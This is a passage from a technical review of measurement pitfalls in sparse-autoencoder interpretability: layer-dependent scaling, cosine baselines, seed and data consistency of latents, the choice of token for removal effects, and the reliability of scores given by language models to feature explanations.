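The residual stream is a running sum, so it usually gets longer from layer to layer. In most current language models, each attention or MLP block first rescales its input to a standard size. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, explain that at the start of training, all blocks therefore add vectors of about the same size. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple calculation of what follows. If each of L layers adds an independent vector of length 1, the average squared length of the sum is L, so:

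typical length after L layers ≈ √L

The stream would have a length of 2 after four layers and 4 after sixteen. This calculation doesn't account for what the model learns in training, and real growth varies a lot. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base, across the layers it analysed. According to *LayerRoPE* (2026), growth between the input and the final layers often reaches several orders of magnitude.

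As a result, an activation of 5 doesn't mean the same thing at two layers. Suppose one latent adds a vector of length 5 to a stream of length 50, and a latent at a later layer adds a vector of the same length to a stream of length 200. The first vector is 10% as long as the stream and the second is 2.5%. The next block rescales its input before using it, so removing the second vector will usually change the rescaled input much less than removing the first. Multiplying activations by the length of the decoder vector, as Templeton and colleagues do, makes them comparable between dictionaries at one layer but not between layers.

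The simplest remedy is to divide each activation by the average length of the stream at its layer. A researcher can also set the firing threshold at a percentile, but this makes the firing rate the same at every layer. AUC needs no such correction, because multiplying all of a feature's activations by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

### When unrelated vectors look similar

Cosine similarity ignores length, so the growth of the stream does not affect it directly:

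cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (length of u × length of v)

Cosine similarity can also mislead, because unrelated vectors can point in similar directions. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the average cosine between randomly chosen words at every layer of three language models. In GPT-2, it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and then rose to almost 1 in the last layer. If random words average 0.99, two uses of the same word with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than a typical pair of unrelated words.

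Here is a made-up example in which two vectors have a cosine of 0.4 at each of two layers:

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine of random pairs | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation of random pairs | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Observed cosine | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Observed cosine minus the layer's average | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Distance from the average, in standard deviations | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Random pairs at least this similar | 16% | 0.02% |

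At layer A, about one random pair in six has a cosine of at least 0.4, so that value is unremarkable. At layer B, only about one pair in 4,300 does, assuming the cosines are normally distributed.

Ethayarajh corrects for this by subtracting each layer's average cosine similarity, estimated from 1,000 random words. This makes average similarities comparable across layers, but judging a single pair also requires knowing the spread. If the standard deviation at layer A were 0.03 instead of 0.10, a cosine of 0.4 would be unusual there too, since only about one random pair in 2,300 would reach it.

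*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) looks for cases in which a layer's contribution to the stream points against the previous layer's contribution on the same token, which it defines as a cosine below −0.1. To check this cutoff, the paper compares contributions from adjacent layers on different tokens. Their cosines have an average of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033, so the cutoff is about three standard deviations below the average. Assuming random directions spread evenly over the model's 4,096 dimensions would give a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or 0.016, and misleadingly place the cutoff more than six standard deviations away. The real contributions concentrate in roughly 500 to 800 dimensions, so chance similarities are larger.

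When the baseline is very high, scores above it fall within a narrow range after subtraction. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found average similarities above 0.90 between unrelated questions in several Qwen models, so even identical vectors would score less than 0.10 after subtraction. Dividing the result by one minus the baseline gives identical vectors a score of 1 again. In the example above, this gives 0.14 at layer A and 0.37 at layer B.

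A quick check for crowding is to divide the length of the average vector by the average length of the vectors. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses this ratio alongside the average cosine of 10,000 random pairs. If all vectors have the same length, the average cosine is the square of the ratio, so a ratio of 0.55 gives an average cosine of about 0.3.

Crowding does not always increase with depth. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the last token's activations for different prompts and found average cosines of about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral models and 0.8 in a Pythia model, with little change across layers. According to the paper, earlier work had found that cosines rose with depth in Llama, but that work compared tokens of the same prompt, which influence each other. The random pairs should therefore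 differ from the pairs under study only in the relation of interest. For example, a comparison of two latents' decoder vectors needs a baseline from random pairs of decoder vectors, not from pairs of activations.

### A few large values can dominate

Sometimes a single dimension causes most of the cosine similarity between vectors. Suppose every vector has 768 entries. One entry is 50 in every vector, and the others vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The average cosine between two such vectors is about 2,500 / (2,500 + 767), or 0.77, even though the other 767 entries are unrelated.

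In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found this pattern in four language models. In two late layers of XLNet, one dimension accounted for more than 99% of the average cosine similarity between random words. They then removed the largest dimensions and checked how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. After they removed one of the 768 dimensions in BERT's layer 11, the new cosines explained only 5% of the variance in the old ones, so similarity scores at that layer had depended mostly on that one dimension. The same test on BERT's input layer gave 99.9%.

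Timkey and van Schijndel set these dimensions to zero and found that they did not have a matching influence on the models' predictions. To correct for this, they standardise each dimension within the layer by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Cosine similarities then agreed better with human judgements of word similarity, and the late layers no longer looked much worse than the earlier ones, which indicates that the apparent decline had come largely from the metric. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) reports a similarly dominant dimension in every layer of the speech model wav2vec2 except the input.

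A single token can also dominate a layer's averages. Many language models place a special marker at the start of a text, and its activations can be much larger than those of ordinary tokens. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, found that a released Gemma Scope dictionary's reconstructions explained 86% of the variance in activations when the first position was excluded and −350% when it was included. The negative figure means that the reconstruction error was several times the variance to be explained. Researchers should exclude these markers before computing a layer's averages, including the baselines described above.

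### Scores across layers

*SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a language model to explain latents, scored its explanations at five depths of Gemma-2-9B. All three scores were highest at 30% of the model's depth and dipped at 50%. Between 70% and 90% depth, the score for predicting which inputs activate a latent recovered to more than 80%, while the score for predicting the latent's effect on the output kept falling, reaching its lowest value at 90% depth. Reporting only the layer at 30% depth would give the highest scores and miss this difference.

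The shape of the curve can also depend on which part of the output someone measures. Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on its computations for later tokens but did affect its prediction at the current token. Single features may behave differently from whole layers, but this result is a reason to expect that the effect of removing a feature will vary with depth differently when measured at the current token than when measured several tokens later.

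It therefore makes sense to report a curve over layers instead of only the best layer. The best of 26 layers, like the best of several thresholds, will look better than it is unless the researcher chooses it on separate data. Relative depth is more useful than layer number for comparing models. When Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from the layers of a shallow model to those of a deeper one, layers at the same relative depth matched best.

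Many reliability studies use only one layer per model, so it is unclear how far their results apply to other layers. Van der Ben and colleagues, for example, varied the corpus, the sample of examples, the model that writes explanations, the wording of the explanations and the dictionary size, but not the layer.

### MLP, attention and the residual stream

*The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared components in Gemma-2 2B and 9B on prompts that ask for facts. It used dictionaries for the residual stream after attention, the activations inside the MLP, and the residual stream after the MLP. It also tested individual MLP neurons that an earlier method had identified as important for facts.

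One measure was the relative fall in the probability of the correct answer caused by removing the selected features. The other was an interpretability score, the correlation between a feature's real activations and those a language model predicted.

Removing latents from the stream after the MLP lowered the probability of the answer by about 85%. The drop was about a tenth smaller for latents inside the MLP and about half as large for neurons. Removing only the most active latent after the MLP lowered the probability by about 60%, three times as much as removing the most active neuron. Average interpretability scores were about 0.6 for latents after and inside the MLP, 0.5 for latents after attention, and 0.15 for neurons. The neurons' average is low partly because one fact can activate 20 or more of them, many only weakly. But even the most active neurons scored below 0.4 when the researchers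 tested them one at a time, compared with about 0.7 for the most active latents.

The comparison probably overstates how much more latents matter than neurons. To remove a latent, Chen and colleagues rebuilt the activations from the dictionary without that latent and put the result back into the model. The fall in probability can therefore include the effect of reconstruction error. They set neurons directly to zero, which adds no such error. A fairer test would first replace the activations with the full reconstruction, then measure how much further the probability falls when the latent is removed.

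Location also affects the result. The stream after the MLP contains everything that earlier layers have added, while the MLP's activations contain only what one layer computes, so a larger removal effect in the stream is unsurprising. The researchers also selected latents whose activation exceeded a fraction of the highest activation at any layer. Without rescaling, this rule favours layers with large activations. The interpretability scores don't involve removal, so they are better evidence that latents are easier to explain than neurons on these prompts, but they don't show that one component is best in general.

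### Width and sparsity

A dictionary with more latents often splits a concept into more specific ones. Suppose a small dictionary has one latent for medicine doses, while a larger one has separate latents for milligram amounts (60% of doses), tablet counts (30%) and infusion rates (10%). Even if all three latents are perfect, the best has a recall of only 0.60 for "medicine doses". Comparing the best single latent in each dictionary would therefore make the larger dictionary seem to represent doses worse. Counting a dose as detected when any of the three latents fires would give a recall of 1.

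Width and sparsity can also fix a metric by design. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. If all k are positive, the average firing rate across its latents is:

average firing rate = k / (number of latents)

With 16,384 latents, the average firing rate is 0.49% for k = 80 and 0.98% for k = 160. With 65,536 latents and k = 80, it is 0.12%. A difference in average firing rate between these dictionaries reflects their settings, not the model. Individual latents can still fire at different rates, but when k falls, a latent may stop firing on weak examples only because other latents have larger activations there.

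### Random seeds

Two dictionaries trained with the same settings can also contain different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. Because latents have no natural order, Paulo and Belrose first paired them across the two dictionaries using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity.

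They did this separately for encoder and decoder vectors. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. For two dictionaries of 32,768 latents trained on an MLP in the small model Pythia-160M, 42% of latents were shared. For dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight dictionaries.

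The unshared latents were harder to interpret on average, but some had very good explanations. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87. Its closest match in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it, and was explained as firing on small groups of characters inside longer words. If a researcher finds no latent for a concept, a dictionary trained with a new seed might contain one.

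Wider dictionaries and larger values of k lowered the overlap, while longer training raised it. The overlap was nearly constant across Pythia's middle layers but lower in the early layers and the last layer. MLP dictionaries overlapped more than residual-stream dictionaries on GPT-2 and SmolLM, but not on Pythia.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, are more optimistic. Their measure matches the decoder vectors of two dictionaries one to one and averages the cosines, ignoring signs:

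consistency = (1/n) × Σ |cos(aᵢ, matched partner of aᵢ)|

For TopK dictionaries on Pythia-160M, this reached about 0.80. Paulo and Belrose found 42% on the same model, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the studies measured different things under different settings.

| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Component | MLP, sixth layer | Residual stream, layer 8 |
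| Latents | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 500 million |
| Measure | Share of latents with encoder and decoder cosines of at least 0.7 | Average decoder cosine |
| Result | 42% | 0.80 |

An average cosine of 0.80 doesn't determine what share of pairs pass a cut of 0.7. All of them pass if every pair has a cosine of 0.80, but only 50% pass if half have 0.95 and half have 0.65. Even two sets of 16,384 random directions in Pythia's 768 dimensions would average roughly 0.15 rather than zero, because each direction gets a partner chosen for its similarity.

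Song and colleagues also tuned each type of autoencoder for the highest consistency, so their result shows what careful tuning can achieve, which a typical published dictionary may not reach. The tuning may also explain why they found TopK dictionaries among the most consistent of seven types, while Paulo and Belrose found them less consistent than the basic design on GPT-2. Neither study shows which type is more stable in general.

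Consistency was lower for rare latents. The average cosine was 0.51 for latents that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, and 0.96 for those that fired more than about 27,000 times. Latent 4217, which fires 1,000 times per million tokens, would belong to a group that averaged 0.84. A language model also compared written explanations of matched latents on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.3 and pairs with cosines below 0.11 averaged 1.7, but the model rated only 20 pairs from each group.

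Two dictionaries can both be right even when their consistency is low. Song and colleagues also trained autoencoders on artificial data with 80 known features. Dictionaries with 160 latents recovered the known features well, with an average cosine of 0.95, but agreed with each other less, at 0.77. When there are more latents than features, two runs can represent the same feature with different latents. High consistency does not prove that the dictionaries are valid, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, because two runs can make the same mistake.

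### The amount of training data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, published in October 2026, tested how much data a dictionary needs before its latents become reproducible. They trained four types of autoencoder on three language models with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared each with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million. The matching followed Paulo and Belrose, with two levels of agreement. A latent has the "same partner" if the encoder and decoder matchings agree on its counterpart, and it is a "strict match" if both cosines also exceed 0.7. These are the results for two of the dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B:

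| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: strict match | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

Reconstruction needed far less data. One ReLU dictionary preserved 99.3% of the model's predictive performance with 5 million tokens and 99.5% with 500 million. Most other scores on SAEBench showed no steady trend as the data increased. So two dictionaries can score about equally well on average even when few of their latents match, and a good average score is weak evidence that a particular latent would appear again.

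Having the same partner is a weak form of agreement. In one pair with cosines of around 0.5, the small-data latent's explanation was about medical topics, and its partner's was about mathematical expressions and code. Part of this agreement may come from the starting weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latent has the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be extremely unlikely by chance and suggests that the runs began from the same initial weights. If so, runs with independent seeds would probably agree less. A second reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens would also make the study easier to interpret, because two such dictionaries might themselves share well under 100% of their latents.

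The results also depend on which activations are used to train the dictionary. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with a method that picks activations far from those already chosen. The second method produced higher autointerpretability scores in 79% of comparisons but worse reconstruction. With 5 million tokens, it selected activations that were 29% longer than average, so the dictionary learned from an unusual subset of the model's activations.

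Different latents can still describe much the same information. According to Ghosh and colleagues, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found that latents that change with the seed add little to reconstruction and lie in groups of directions that do recur. To check a claim about one latent, researchers can train or download a second dictionary, find the latent's closest match and measure the same metric on it. If there is no close match, the claim should cover only that latent in that dictionary. These results also come from few layers, since Song and colleagues took their main results from one layer of one model and Ghosh and colleagues used one layer in each of three models.

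### Which token the removal effect comes from

A latent fires on many tokens, so a researcher measuring its causal effect must decide where to remove it. Researchers usually choose the token where its activation is highest. Noël points out in an August 2026 preprint that this choice depends on the dictionary, because the dictionary computes the activations. Two dictionaries with nearly the same latent can lead researchers to measure it at different tokens.

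Suppose two dictionaries both contain latent 4217. In the first, the latent activates most strongly on "200 mg" in a leaflet, where removing it changes the model's prediction a lot. In the second, it activates most strongly on "mg" in a table of drug prices, where removing it changes the prediction little. A researcher who measures each effect at the token with the highest activation would report that the latent matters more in the first dictionary, even if removing it would have the same effect in both dictionaries when measured at the same token.

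Noël measures the effect at token t by how much removing the latent changes the model's prediction for the next token:

effect at t = KL(prediction with the latent ‖ prediction without it)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when the two are identical.

The experiment needed dictionaries in which a given latent number always means the same thing. Dictionaries trained from different seeds don't have this property, so Noël trained six TopK dictionaries from the same initial weights. One used the basic recipe, and each of the others changed one choice: two kept the decoder close to its starting directions, to different degrees, one used a tenth of the learning rate, one had half as many active latents, and one saw the training text in a different order. Each trained on 12 million tokens. Noël did this at layer 12 of 26 in two small Google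 models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B, and sampled 240 latents that were active in all six dictionaries.

On 384 passages of 512 tokens, the selected token was the same in two of the Gemma-2-2B dictionaries for 13.9% of latents on average. This is about four times the 3.5% expected from random selection among the tokens where the latent fires, but most comparisons still use two different tokens. For Gemma-3-1B, average agreement was 11.3%.

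More text lowers the agreement between dictionaries, since there are more tokens to select from. On Gemma-2-2B, agreement was 18.1% with 96 passages, 13.9% with 384 and 10.0% with 1,536.

Noël then divided the variance in removal effects into parts. One part comes from latents that have large effects in every dictionary, and another comes from dictionaries that give larger effects for all latents. The rest includes variance from latents with unusually large effects in one dictionary but not in another, which readers would interpret as conflicting results from the dictionaries for those latents. Noël estimated this last part twice for the same latents, once with each dictionary's own preferred tokens and once with a common set of tokens for all six dictionaries.

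| Model | Latents compared | Disagreement at each dictionary's own tokens | Disagreement at shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 93 | 7.6% of variance | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 53 | 11.9% of variance | 2.4% |

Most of the apparent disagreement between dictionaries came from the tokens. The method sets negative estimates to zero, so the 0.0% means the remaining disagreement was too small to detect.

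The rule for choosing shared tokens could have contributed to this result. It favoured tokens where even the lowest of the six activations was high, which avoids tokens on which the dictionaries differ. Noël tested a second rule that started from every dictionary's own top tokens and kept those where all six fired. Under this rule, the disagreement was still 0.0% for Gemma-2-2B, but it was 6.3% for Gemma-3-1B. The result for the smaller model is therefore less secure, because about half of its original fall disappears.

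The choice of token matters even within one dictionary. In an earlier analysis of 200 latents on Gemma-2-2B, differences between tokens for the same latent made up 67.4% of the variance, while stable differences between latents made up 16.9% and disagreement between dictionaries 12.5%. From these shares, we can estimate how much of the variance in one dictionary's scores would reflect stable differences between latents:

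one token per latent: 16.9 / (16.9 + 12.5 + 67.4) = 0.17

average of six tokens: 16.9 / (16.9 + 12.5 + 67.4/6) = 0.42

Ranking latents by their effect at a single token would therefore mostly rank the tokens. Noël could not explain why the effect is larger at some tokens than at others. The token's position in the text and the strength of the activation together explained only 0.5% of the differences.

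The study is a preprint by a single author, who withdrew several claims during the project, including the main conclusion of an earlier version, because they no longer held with better controls or more text. Both models are small and from the same family. The comparison at shared tokens includes only latents that fire on some of the same tokens in all six dictionaries, which were 55% of those evaluated for one model and 35% for the other. The excluded latents fired less consistently at the same tokens, so the problem may be larger for them, but the experiment can't establish that.

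The dictionaries were also trained on far less data than published ones. To check whether this caused the disagreement about tokens, Noël compared six released Gemma Scope dictionaries, matching latents by their decoder vectors. Pairs of dictionaries gave the same token for 30% to 48% of matched latents. Even among near-identical latents, with cosines above 0.9, agreement reached only about 60%. These figures may be higher than for independent dictionaries, since the Gemma Scope team told Paulo and Belrose that every Gemma Scope dictionary used the same random seed. The check confirms that published dictionaries lead to different tokens, but it does not repeat the variance analysis, which needs latents that correspond exactly.

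To compare a latent across dictionaries, a researcher can collect the tokens where it fires in every dictionary, draw several by a rule that favours no dictionary, and average the effects. With only one dictionary, the researcher can draw tokens at random from each band of activation to avoid relying on the strongest firing.

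## Scoring explanations with a language model

An autointerpretability score depends on the feature, the model that writes the explanation, the model that tests it, and the passages each model reads. A low score can therefore come from a feature with no clear meaning, a poor explanation, a weak scorer, or an unrepresentative set of passages.

### The procedure

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe an open-source version of the procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran a model over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, an "explainer" model (Llama 3.1 70B) received 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed, and wrote a short explanation. A second model, the scorer, then received this explanation and new passages without activations, and predicted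 where the latent fires. The score measures how well the predictions match the real activations.

In a July 2024 post on an earlier version of the software, the research group EleutherAI describes two ways an explanation can fail. Suppose a latent fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, because it also predicts firings on "bus stop", while "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, because it misses the firings after "won't". Random test passages would rarely show that the first explanation is too broad, because few contain other uses of "stop", such as "bus stop".

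### Four scores

Most studies use one or more of these scores:

| Score | What the scorer does | How researchers compute the score | Score expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts each token's activation | Correlation between predicted and real activations | 0 |
| Detection | Decides whether each passage activates the feature | Balanced accuracy or AUC | 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked tokens in each passage fit the explanation | Balanced accuracy or AUC | 0.5 |
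| Purity | Rates how clearly each passage expresses the explained concept | Average precision, with passages ranked by activation | Share of rated passages with the concept |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of activating passages that the scorer accepts and the share of other passages that it rejects. Some papers score detection with plain accuracy, which depends on the mix of passages. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* lists 2 top passages, 10 chosen by importance sampling (which favours high activations) and 2 random ones. If only the first 12 activate the latent, a scorer that always answers yes will have an accuracy of 0.86.

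Latent 4217 can show how the scores differ. Suppose its explanation is "medicine doses", and the scorer reads "Take 200 mg twice a day".

| | Take | 200 | mg | twice | a | day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The simulation score on this passage is 0.77 because the scorer also predicts activity on "twice" and "day". Detection gives full credit because the scorer only has to identify that the latent fires somewhere in the passage. In fuzzing, the scorer would correctly accept the passage with "200 mg" marked, but might wrongly accept it with "twice a day" marked.

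Purity evaluates the feature's activations against the explanation. Suppose the scorer rates five passages, and their activations from highest to lowest are 9 (a dose), 7 (a dose), 5 (a recipe), 3 (a dose) and 0 (a weather report). Precision at the three doses is 1, 1 and 0.75, so purity, their average, is 0.92. The recipe lowers purity because it activates the feature more strongly than the third dose does.

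*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced purity and three other measures. Clarity tests whether text that a language model writes from the explanation activates the feature more than random text does. Responsiveness compares the feature's activations on natural passages with and without the concept. Both use |2 × AUC − 1|, which rescales AUC so that chance is 0. Faithfulness tests whether changing the activation makes the model write more about the concept.

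A feature can have a high simulation score but low purity. When Puri and colleagues selected the 10% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct features with the highest simulation scores, average clarity and responsiveness were only slightly better than for the whole sample, and purity was worse. They suggest this is because the explainer's training optimised for simulation scores.

Scores also depend on the quality of the scorer. Puri and colleagues compared several models' ratings with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o mini matched 93% of GPT-4o's "not expressed" ratings and 79% of its "clearly expressed" ratings, but only 45% of its "partly expressed" ratings. Purity avoids this least reliable category by leaving out passages rated "partly expressed", but the scorer still determines which passages those are.

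Paulo and colleagues compared explanation scores with people's ratings of how well 81 explanations fitted about 700 passages. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. With 81 explanations, the approximate 95% intervals for fuzzing (0.56 to 0.79) and simulation (0.44 to 0.72) overlap widely, so the result does not establish which score is best.

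### Which examples the explainer reads

An explainer can only describe the passages it receives. Paulo and colleagues compared explanations written from the passages that activated a feature most strongly, from a random sample of activating passages, and from a sample spread evenly over ten ranges of activation. They tested more than 500 features, each on 100 activating passages (ten from every range) and 100 that did not activate the feature.

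Explanations based on the strongest examples were concise and best at rejecting passages that do not activate the feature, but they were worse at recognising weaker activations and scored lower on average. Random and evenly spread samples gave similar scores and covered more of the activations, but the evenly spread samples sometimes led to explanations too broad to be useful.

The test passages can determine which explanation appears better, as in this made-up example:

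| | Explanation from the strongest examples | Explanation from all ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest tenth of firings recognised | 95% | 90% |
| All firings recognised | 65% | 85% |
| Other passages rejected | 98% | 85% |
| Balanced accuracy, tested on the strongest tenth | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Balanced accuracy, tested on all firings | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Researchers who write and test explanations using only top examples would choose the first explanation and would not discover that it misses 35% of the firings. But a test that covers every range favours explanations written from every range, as EleutherAI acknowledges. Which test is better depends on whether the claim is about strong activations or all of them, and reporting the score for each range avoids having to choose.

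Even testing a label on passages from every range may not show that it is too general. Puri and colleagues describe a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but is labelled "belt". The label scored high on responsiveness and purity because it fitted the natural passages that activated the feature. It scored low on clarity because texts about belts did not activate the feature. Testing a label on text written from it can therefore find errors that can't be found from the passages that activate the feature.

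### Passing the test without the explanation

A scorer's accuracy is evidence for an explanation only if the scorer needs the explanation to do well. Chen (2026) found in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that several public tests contain other clues. One set of 1,001 fuzzing runs on 500 random GPT-2 small latents came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features with explanations and scores.

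Neuronpedia cuts its activating passages to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so it falls on the ninth token in 91.3% of them. The correct marks therefore nearly always include the ninth token, and the incorrect ones almost never do. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations.

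The stored runs do not record which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software. If the incorrect marks had been in random positions, the rule would score 0.880 and would no longer reliably outscore the language models. But a rule that only counts the marks scored 0.969, and it does not depend on where the incorrect marks were.

The language models may not have used these clues, since they rarely made the same mistake as the ninth-token rule on the few items it got wrong (16 per scorer). Even so, because the clues were available, 0.838 is less impressive than it looks. Chen recommends reporting the best score that any rule can achieve on the same items without reading the explanation, and testing the scorer with explanations shuffled between features. On passages cut at random positions, one scorer had a simulation score of 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013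 with shuffled ones, so it was clearly using the explanations.

### Scoring without an explanation

An explanation can score badly because the feature is hard to interpret or because the explainer did a poor job, and we can't tell which from the score alone. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) therefore adapt existing methods to work without a written explanation and compare the results with human evaluations.

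In an intruder test, a language model reads four passages that activate the feature and one that does not, and has to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. If the model does much better, the four passages share something it can recognise, even if that is hard to put into words.

The result of an intruder test still depends on the passages chosen. A random passage is easier to pick out from four top examples than a near miss is from four weak ones. The test also produces no label, so it cannot replace an explanation when someone needs to know what the feature responds to.

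Some features score poorly on all tests of this kind because the inputs that activate them have little in common. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model write words associated with reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. A feature with a low score may therefore still have an understandable role.

### An experiment on reliability

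In a July 2026 study, van der Ben and colleagues measured how much simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores change when researchers vary one part of the procedure. They used latents from layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 16 of Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, and Gemini Flash was always the scorer.

| What varied | Versions compared |
|---|---|
| Corpus | The Pile, C4, Wikipedia and computer code |
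| Draw | Five random sets of 10 passages from each latent's 100 strongest |
| Explainer | Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini |
| Wording | The original explanation and three paraphrases |
| Architecture | BatchTopK, Matryoshka and standard ReLU dictionaries |

They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = (variance between features) / (variance between features + variance within features)

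The variance between features comes from stable differences, as when one feature scores higher than another every time. The variance within features comes from the same feature scoring differently in repeated measurements. An ICC of 1 means that repeats agree perfectly, and 0 means that there are no stable differences. Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor and values of at least 0.75 good. The first value in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus:

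| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Changing the explainer made little difference to individual features' detection scores, but a feature's simulation score on one draw was almost useless for predicting its score on another. The formula contains only variances, which cannot be negative, so an estimate just below zero usually means that the experiment found no stable differences. The paper instead interprets the negative values as agreement below chance. The 95% interval for Pythia's −0.02 also includes zero.

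The paper calls fuzzing unreliable under every condition, but its average fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, so the scorer did little better than guessing. The scorers in the Neuronpedia runs averaged 0.838 on their fuzzing items. The low ICCs may therefore reflect how this study set up the task more than fuzzing in general.

The simulation results have a similar problem. The paper describes simulation as predicting activations token by token, but the instructions in its published prompt are to give one number per text. A correlation over a few texts is much noisier than one over hundreds of tokens.

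The high values for wording may be slightly inflated, because Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them for Pythia instead, the ICC fell from 0.65 to 0.46 for purity but stayed high for detection, at 0.87.

### ICC depends on which features you sample

A low ICC can mean that the measurement is noisy or that the features are alike. If the noise variance and the variance between features are both 0.01, the ICC is 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.5. If the sampled features were more similar, with a variance of 0.002, the ICC would be 0.002 / 0.012 = 0.17, even though the measurement would be just as precise.

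This affects one of the largest contrasts in the table. Detection on Apertus had an ICC of 0.93 for wording and 0.07 for draws, which seems to show that draws matter far more. But the samples of features differed. The standard deviation of their scores was about 0.16 in the wording experiment and 0.05 in the draws experiment. Multiplying the total variance by (1 − ICC) gives an estimate of the noise:

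| Detection on Apertus | Total variance | ICC | Noise variance | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.0248 | 0.93 | 0.0018 | 0.04 |
| Draw | 0.0024 | 0.07 | 0.0022 | 0.05 |

A new draw therefore changed individual detection scores only slightly more than a paraphrase did. Most of the difference between 0.93 and 0.07 comes from the features. The same calculation gives a similar result for Pythia.

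The noise is also close to the smallest change the test can register. Detection used only 20 yes-or-no answers per feature, so one answer changes the score by 0.05. The features in the draws experiment also differed by about 0.05, so a measurement this coarse could not have ranked them reliably.

Simulation was less stable across draws than across wordings. After removing changes that affected all features together, the standard deviation of the noise was about 0.25 for draws and 0.12 for wording on Pythia, and 0.28 and 0.12 on Apertus.

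### When every score moves together

Those common changes were large, with average simulation scores on Pythia of 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 for the five draws. With 239 features, independent errors would move the average by only about 0.02, so something that affected all the features must have changed from draw to draw. The averages followed almost the same pattern on Apertus, and purity also varied widely across draws. The paper does not explain the variation.

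The ICC formula used for draws treats a shift across all features as noise. Removing these shifts, using the published averages and standard deviations, raises the ICC for simulation to about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus. These estimates are rough but still very low, so the paper's conclusion about individual features holds.

The shifts also affect how to interpret one of the paper's examples. Latent 2208 received nearly the same explanation in all five draws, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues correctly use it to show that similar explanations do not guarantee similar scores. However, in four of the five draws the latent's score was within 0.1 of that draw's average for all latents, so most of its apparent instability was shared with the other latents.

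### How much the top ten overlap

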